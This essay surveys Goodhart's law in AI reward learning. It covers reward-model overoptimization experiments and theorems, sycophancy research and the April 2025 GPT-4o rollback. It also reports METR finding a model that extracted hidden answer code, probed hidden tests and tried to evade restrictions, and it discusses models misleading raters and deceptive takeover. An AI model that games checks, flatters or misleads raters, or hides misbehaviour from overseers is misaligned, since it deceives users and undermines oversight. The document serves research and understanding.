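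Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Similarly, choosing the highest-scoring of many summaries selects partly for quality and partly for scoring errors in the summary's favour, so the chosen summary's score tends to overstate its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. Garrabrant considered it by far the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

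Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches situations unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished two causes. A learner may have fitted a rule that is too simple, such as a straight line through a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change outside the observed range. A reward model trained on clips of a clumsy agent can go wrong in either way when a better policy reaches new parts of a game. One remedy Garrabrant suggested was regularization, which discourages extreme solutions. The KL penalty in the summarization work serves this purpose.

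In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, someone might notice that basketball players are tall and take up the sport to grow taller. Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example. The grasping robot of 2017 is arguably one, because it produced the appearance of a grasp without the actual grasp that normally causes it.

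Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal, like the aspiring professional who lies about his height. Garrabrant's AI example was a system that does what people want while it is weak and pursues something else once it can take over. To exploit a reward model in this way, a policy would need a goal of its own and some understanding of how its trainers score it. The Atari agents showed no sign of either. Manheim and Garrabrant also discussed a case closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, a story in which the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty rewarded any method that raised the measured number, and a learned reward does the same when it trains a policy.

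Garrabrant thought that researchers understood very little about preventing the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Employers can keep a performance measure secret from their staff, but he doubted that secrecy would work against a superintelligence. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* takes a more relaxed view of the regressional and extremal forms, describing both as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid if someone can persuade them to. Goodhart's law therefore does not by itself imply a catastrophe, and any forecast of one needs a claim about which mechanism is at work and how large the error becomes.

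### How much a proxy can cost

A small calculation shows how far the cost can vary. Let the proxy score *M* be the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution:

$$M = V + X, \qquad V \sim N(0,1), \quad X \sim N(0,1)$$

Suppose someone generates 1,000 samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The score *M* is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, the true value and the error, so its standard deviation is √2 and the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because the true value and the error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the chosen sample's true value averages about 2.3.

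Someone who could see the true values would have obtained 3.24, so choosing by the proxy gets about 71% of the possible gain. With a million samples, the best score averages about 6.9 and the true value of that sample about 3.4. As the search grows, the score overstates the true value by more and more, but the result keeps improving.

If *V* stays the same but the error comes from a distribution with heavier tails, extreme errors become much more common. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for example, looks like an ordinary bell curve near the middle, but the chance of an error above a large number *x* is about 1/(2*x*²). An error above 20 turns up about once in 800 draws, while a true value above 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples now typically scores around 27, and nearly all of that is error.

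It is possible to work out how much true value remains. A sample with score *m* and true value *v* must have an error of *m* − *v*. For large *m*, the probability density of that error is proportional to

$$(m-v)^{-3} \approx m^{-3}\left(1 + \frac{3v}{m}\right)$$

Samples with a higher true value are therefore slightly more likely to have reached the score, since they needed a little less luck. Averaging *v* over its normal distribution with these weights gives

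$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

At a score of 27, the expected true value is about 0.1. The best of a million samples has an average true value of about 0.004. Mild selection would have worked better, because a sample that scores 3 on this proxy has an expected true value of about 0.9. Above that score, a higher score mostly reflects a larger error.

Calling a reward model a proxy could thus mean that people lose 29% of the possible gain or almost all of it. Tests on ordinary cases may not reveal which, since two reward models can agree with people equally often on typical summaries but make very different errors on unusual ones.

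Even with heavy tails, the winning sample in this example is on average no worse than one picked at random. But Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized policy produced garbled summaries that were plainly worse than a random sample. Optimization does harm only when a high score comes at the expense of something people value.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this possibility in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their model resembles Russell's remark about objectives that leave out variables. The world has *L* attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The agent indefinitely optimizes a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which optimizing any such proxy eventually makes the person's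 total utility arbitrarily low.

For example, suppose a person's utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, the attributes *a* and *b* share a budget of 2, and the proxy counts only *a*. If *a* starts at 0.2, utility starts at −1.02. The agent moves resources from *b* to *a*, which at first benefits the person, and utility reaches its maximum of 0 when each attribute has 1. The agent continues because the proxy still rises. Utility falls to −1.66 when *a* reaches 1.9 and to −6.2 when it reaches 1.999, and it has no lower limit as *b* approaches zero.

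The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes the loss of *b* infinitely bad. If utility were √*a* + √*b*, it would start at 1.79, peak at 2 and end at 1.41. The person would end up somewhat worse off than at the start, which is a reason to stop early but not a disaster. The theorem therefore shows what follows if people's values have that kind of structure, but it does not establish Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile.

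A reward model also differs from the proxy in the theorem because nobody chooses a list of attributes for it. It takes a whole clip or summary as input and could in principle respond to anything in it. But it can lack information about whatever raters don't notice or can't see, and in that respect it may act like an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that outcomes improve when the person can update the proxy as the agent works, which fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that feedback has to continue throughout training. Updates can only help while the person notices what is being lost and can still correct the agent.

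### Yudkowsky's 2018 critique and Christiano's replies

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's plan for aligning advanced AI, and Christiano added replies to the text. The plan, capability amplification, begins with a system that imitates a person thinking for a short time, perhaps a day. Many copies then cooperate on problems too hard for one copy, a new system learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats. The plan differs from the 2017 method, but Yudkowsky explained its appeal by comparing it with reinforcement learning on human approval, and in doing so he gave his main objections to that approach.

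One objection was that people are easy to manipulate. He imagined training a system to get high marks from people much less intelligent than it is. He expected that by default it would "hack" these people, "who are not secure systems", because manipulating them would earn the high marks it was trained to get.

Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search for whatever wins approval, in which case "we're back to square one". He planned to increase a system's abilities without such a search. Whether this is possible depends on how far intellectual work can be divided into small pieces. He hoped to settle that question by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiments. Yudkowsky doubted that people who each understood a small part could keep the whole group aligned when nobody understood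 what the group was doing.

Yudkowsky called another difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose the trainers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else. They can easily check that it solves the cube, which is X, by running it on scrambled cubes and counting its moves. Checking that it does nothing else is much harder. The program might solve every cube while also manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and no simple score measures the absence of every possible hidden extra. Yudkowsky added that this favours careless developers, who can train on the test for X straight away, while careful developers have to solve a new problem first.

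A comparison between two outputs has the same limitation. The reward model learns which output looked better to the rater, but nothing about properties the rater could not detect.

Christiano accepted the problem but held that reinforcement learning optimizes the agent only for X, although it may produce an agent that itself pursues Y. He proposed two steps. A more capable overseer would examine each action for undesirable side effects, with some access to the agent's thinking, for instance by sharing part of its network. Researchers would also search for situations in which the agent was especially likely to behave badly, or for proofs that it would not. Christiano considered both steps hard but did not yet see a reason to be very pessimistic about them. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

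Exact imitation interested Yudkowsky because it would avoid both difficulties. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person's behaviour has the same properties as the original. It doesn't search for outputs that win approval, so nothing pushes it to manipulate anyone, and it has no hidden Y that the person lacks. Yudkowsky was willing to count Christiano as reasonably aligned for this purpose.

The guarantee disappears quickly when the copy is inexact, though how quickly depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably still be safe. But if the only thing known about the copy is that people cannot tell it from a human, it may have any harmful property that people cannot detect. Yudkowsky also thought that exact imitation would require an extremely capable system, because an imitator needs the skills of the person it imitates as well as its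 own. A human is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Developers would therefore need a very powerful AI, which they did not yet know how to align, to produce the aligned one.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan did not rely on it. He wanted imitations that would be less intelligent than the original and make many mistakes, but would still be safe because they would not carry out dangerous optimization. He called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate and said they would also affect other approaches, including MIRI's research on the foundations of agency. Yudkowsky thought the plan did not work as it stood, but he was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use.

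The 2020 summarization policy was trained first by imitation and then by optimization for approval, the two kinds of training that Yudkowsky had contrasted. By his reasoning, its KL penalty offers limited protection, because it penalizes outputs that are improbable under the imitation model, whether or not they have hidden harms. If the imitation model already gives a bad output 1% of the time, the policy can give it every time for a penalty of only β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. The penalty is much better at excluding outputs that the imitation model would almost never produce.

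### Errors that raters share

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that faithfully learns to predict their ratings must also learn their errors. A system that then maximizes the predicted ratings will look for cases in which people make mistakes in its favour. On this account, a more accurate reward model does not remove the problem, because the errors are in the ratings.

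A critic later objected that neural networks tolerate very bad labels. They can learn to recognize handwritten digits from a training set with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. The critic asked why biased ratings should be fatal if such heavy noise reduces performance only a little.

Some arithmetic explains the result about digits. Suppose each picture of a seven has one correct label and twenty labels drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, two of the random labels will also be "seven", so "seven" makes up 3 of the 21 labels, or 14%, while each other digit makes up 2, or just under 10%. The correct label is still the most common because the errors are spread across the other digits.

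In comparisons, the corresponding case is a rater who is often careless. If people choose the better of two clips only 60% of the time, the 2017 formula leads the reward model to score that clip higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap is smaller than it should be but has the right sign, and more data makes the estimate more precise. If the camera angle deceives 80% of raters into preferring a false grasp to a real one, the reward model learns to score the false grasp higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. More data of the same kind makes this estimate more precise too, but doesn't correct its sign.

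The result about noisy labels is therefore good evidence against the idea that careless raters would ruin the method. Item 20 is a different claim, about errors that are explicitly not random. The grasping robot shows that raters can share an error and that even a weak policy can find it. Neither the robot nor the digits can show how often such errors occur or how damaging they are. Item 20 also describes a system that learns and maximizes perfectly, whereas a policy under a KL penalty does neither.

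Eli Tyre pressed this last point with John Wentworth in a later dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre accepted that a reward model would be wrong in places and that people would lose some value there, but he did not see why a slightly inaccurate model should be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that slight inaccuracy would be fine if it were slight everywhere, but he believed that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want. One of his everyday examples was a theme park visit. Someone may spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards is a poor measure of how the day felt.

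Tyre suggested that enough examples might solve this. He thought a trillion varied cases of happy people might limit the learned concept along every dimension that matters, so that any vagueness left at its boundary would be harmless. He would not mind if the AI decided that computer emulations of people could be happy too, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with unconscious figures that only acted happy.

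Wentworth conceded more than Yudkowsky had in arguing against Hibbard. He expected an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness without labelled examples, and he thought an AI that really pursued that concept might turn out all right. But he doubted that training on ratings would make the AI pursue it. He expected heavy optimization for high ratings to produce a system aimed at the rating process itself.

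## What happened when learned rewards were optimized hard

Tyre and Wentworth disagreed about how much people would lose if a system optimized a slightly wrong reward. Researchers can measure part of the answer, and Stiennon and colleagues made a start with their curve for summaries. But each point on the curve took many human comparisons, so it was laborious to find out how the curve depends on the reward model's size or training data.

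### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of people. The three OpenAI researchers took this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, from InstructGPT, the company's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy against one of the small models and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. Because the experiment treated the gold score as the true value, they could see when the small model's score stopped tracking it.

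They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

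The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score:

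$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The unit is one standard deviation of the gold score, and the starting policy averages 0. The number α describes the early gains, and β describes how soon losses overtake them; each method has its own values of both. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

With round values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve for best-of-n sampling peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This is at *d* = α/2β = 2, where the gold score is α²/4β = 1. A *d* of 2 means 4 nats, or keeping the best of about 147 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 answers, at *d* = 3, lowers the gold score to 0.75, although the small reward model gives those answers a higher score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

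The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), then falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. Its gain returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. But reinforcement learning uses far more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so divergence in nats is not directly comparable between the two methods.

Larger reward models could be optimized harder before the gold score began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak from 1 to 1.25 and moves it to *d* = 2.5, the distance reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little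 better than chance. Above that number, gold scores rose with more comparisons. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not give the improvement that 8,000 different ones did.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which is correct. Its best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, and its best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48. Gao and colleagues warned that single questions do not follow a clean trend, but here the gold model preferred an answer that a person who knows the riddle would reject. Their experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They named this as its main limitation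 and cited the grasping robot of 2017.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

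### Decline or collapse

Optimizing a learned reward too hard therefore makes results worse, and in these experiments the decline was predictable. Yudkowsky had argued that a more drastic failure was possible, in which a measure seems to work in a weak system but fails completely in a strong one.

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to explain the fall in the gold score. Since normally distributed noise alone would not produce a peak, they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where length helps. Both formulas predict that the gold score falls without limit as *d* grows, but that is an extrapolation. Within the tested range, the score fell along a smooth curve.

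Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, in one set of runs. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle sooner, as stopping early would have. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If the errors follow the t distribution from the earlier example, about one output in two million has an error above 1,000, and these errors average about 2,000. A policy could give such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the starting policy. Its expected reward would be about 20 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only 0.09 nats.

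Another policy could find outputs with errors above 100,000 and produce them 0.1% of the time. This would raise its expected reward by about 200 and incur a penalty of only 0.016 nats. The gain in reward is ten times the previous policy's and the penalty is smaller, but true quality is the same because nearly all the outputs are ordinary. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 20 would incur a penalty of at least 200 nats.

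Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that a policy ends up no better than it started, which is milder than the word suggests. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist. They thought it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing in actual training.

They looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. But the string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats to a policy's KL divergence and raise its average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it could have missed more exploitable ones.

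Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, results keep improving as the penalty weakens, but Gao and colleagues' curves peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues favoured the explanation that errors and quality are related, because the features that fool a reward model may be ones that people dislike. In one of their examples, a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, however many excellent answers the policy could have given. They also noted that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

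They concluded that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked. The collapse into garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues reported was real, but they produced it deliberately by optimizing far past the point where summary quality peaked. The measurements give little reason to think that ordinary training ends that way.

### Stopping in time

To stop at the peak, a developer has to know where it is. Gao and colleagues could consult the gold model at any point, but they found no clean rule for how the peak moves with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They imagined a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons can carry information about at most 2*M* answers, of which only a fraction *p* are relevant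 to any given prompt. They proved that the average gain over the starting policy, Δ, obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the divergence the policy may use. If *p* is 1% and *M* is 100,000, the second term is about 7.6 nats and the gain is at most 3.9σ. Any divergence beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With 10 million comparisons, the ceiling rises to 4.9σ. A hundred times the data therefore buys about a quarter more improvement.

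Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of *M*, plus a constant, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They left tests with human raters and with policies trained by reinforcement learning for later work.

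Fresh labels are the other remedy. Christiano and colleagues had recommended continued feedback in 2017, and Gao and colleagues estimated its value from their formula. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

$$R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

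With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score from a single round peaks at 0.9, when *d* = 4.5. Four rounds covering the same total distance would score about 2.1. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption and expected the formula to fail if the rounds were too short.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy always exploits a reward model faster. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. The researchers warned that their curves might no longer apply to systems that could.

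In these experiments, early stopping and fresh labels make overoptimization manageable. More labels always help here because the gold model is right by definition, but people can be wrong, so more human labels won't always help.

### When people are the raters

Sycophancy is a tendency to seek people's approval in ways they do not want, such as agreeing with their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. After an assistant answered a factual question, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most of all for Meta's Llama 2. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like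 it.

To find out whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The bias is small in any one comparison but regular, which fits Yudkowsky's earlier argument in *AGI Ruin* that raters' errors would be regular.

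The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to users who believed them: plain corrections, corrections with an explanation, and replies that agreed with the user. For the agreeable replies, they generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from the same workers would not remove the fault.

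Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed with users' false beliefs less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its praise to their tastes. In another test, they instructed a policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and compared two ways of choosing among them. A selector that always chose a truthful answer when one was available still returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model returned one about 75% of the time, so for about half of these misconceptions it chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

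The policy was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model was not the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy across 13 versions of five open model families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which suggests that they were not weighing the objection as evidence. Later training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so the finding does not show that learned rewards alone were responsible.

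In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five different ways of measuring sycophancy across the literature, none of which checked how people perceive the answers.

Besides flattering raters, a model can exploit them by giving answers that are persuasive but incorrect. Wen and colleagues (2024) looked for such answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They followed standard training practice rather than deliberately building a faulty reward, and compared people's verdicts with known correct answers before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. A developer who used these evaluators' ratings to decide when to stop training would stop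 too late.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect.

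OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

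The decline was real, but it was manageable in the ordinary sense because OpenAI reversed it within days. But the company had not detected it from fresh labels. Users' approval was part of both the new reward and the test, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on both. The case also shows that a different reward can keep a fault in check, as the older reward signal had done by OpenAI's account.

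### Rewards that a program computes

Developers have since returned in part to hand-written rewards that involve no rater, especially in mathematics and programming. Software compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its program on a set of tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct. Flattery can't influence these checks, and they don't become erratic on unusual inputs as a neural network can.

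In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its submissions to learn about hidden tests.

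The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these cases. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measure of the model's ability. It also thought the wording of tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

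METR tested a finished model, so its results do not show how the model learned to cheat. Training on automatic checks is a plausible cause, because a model that gets around a test in training receives the same reward as one that solves the problem. The results do show that a check can measure something exactly and still reward behavior its designers did not want.

The classical theorists' objection to learned rewards also covered rewards that weren't learned from people, such as the hand-written score that Soares's broom maximizes. The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol supports this general objection and weakens any version that blames human feedback in particular. Programmed tests avoid flattery and erratic scores, but they give a capable model a reason to look for the answer key.

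Developers can fix a test that a model has beaten, or correct a reward model with new labels, but only if someone notices the problem. METR also noted that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get around restrictions. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. METR wrote that it might worry more if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid being caught.

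## The view that human feedback does not determine human values

Another objection to learned rewards is that no amount of human feedback determines what people value. Even a complete record of what a person would choose is consistent with many accounts of what that person values. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also worked with MIRI, put this objection into mathematical form a few months after the preferences paper appeared.

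### One choice and several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function by watching someone act. They split the person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what she wants. The planner *p* turns those wants into actions, and it contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her behaviour π is the result:

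$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose a rater compares a short, accurate summary with a long, padded one and always picks the long one. At least four explanations fit.

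| How she chooses | What she values | What a helpful system should write |
|---|---|---|
| She picks whichever she values more | The long summary | The long summary |
| She picks whichever she values less | The short summary | The short summary |
| She picks the long one whatever she values | Neither | Either |
| She tries to pick the better one but mistakes length for thoroughness | The short summary | The short summary |

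Showing her the same pair again does not help, because all four explanations predict the same click. Suppose she values the long summary more, the short one more, or both equally. A planner assigns one of two choices to each of these three cases, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 combinations of planner and values. Her choice eliminates 12 combinations and leaves four for each of the three possible values, so it does not change the odds among those values unless some planners are more plausible than others.

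Suppose an AI has to write a summary for her, and each summary is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible mistake is then a loss of 2, and the AI risks it whether it writes the long summary or the short one. Tossing a coin lowers the largest expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann took a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst case.

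A rater's click is also behaviour, so the theorem covers human feedback. The Bradley–Terry formula used in 2017 avoids the problem by assuming a planner in which people pick the clip they value more, apart from random slips. Under that assumption, the rater must value the long summary more. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that this assumption, which they called noisy rationality, explains human behaviour fairly well on various data sets. It fails when people repeat the same mistake, which is also the problem with shared rater errors.

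### Why simplicity does not pick out the right answer

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this rule fails for inferring human values. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the theory.

If a planner and a reward together produce the person's behaviour, π, a program that contains both can compute π by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines then turn π into an empty explanation, such as a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Such explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation.

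The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the true one. It puts a minus sign in front of the true reward and gives the person a planner that flips the sign back before acting. On this account, she wants the opposite of what she really wants and is consistently wrong about how to get it. If the two sign changes add at most 10 bits to an explanation's length, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, then neither explanation starts out more than 1,024 times as probable as the other. No observation can change these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

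Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the true explanation is longer than the empty ones, and argued for this mostly by describing how much information a model of human error must contain. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their behavior would have to include the size of that bias for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. If all this makes the true explanation even 20 bits longer than an empty one, it starts out about a million times less likely. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one in which the true explanation is the single character "0".

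Some of the wrong answers are more dangerous in practice than others. An AI that maximizes "whatever the person would do" only imitates her, and one that learns a reward of zero has no reason to do anything. The reversed reward would be terrible, but the mild assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to exclude it. The theorem thus rules out learning values with no assumptions about people, but it doesn't establish how many assumptions are enough.

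Armstrong and Mindermann called what was missing "normative assumptions", and they did not regard the problem as hopeless. People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Machines can use such assumptions too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, describes a system that infers a person's goal even from a failed attempt. The system models people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and planning again, so it can attribute a dead end to limited foresight.

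### Christiano's concession

Christiano, the main designer of the 2017 method, had already conceded much of this in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy problem and thought it "remains wide open".

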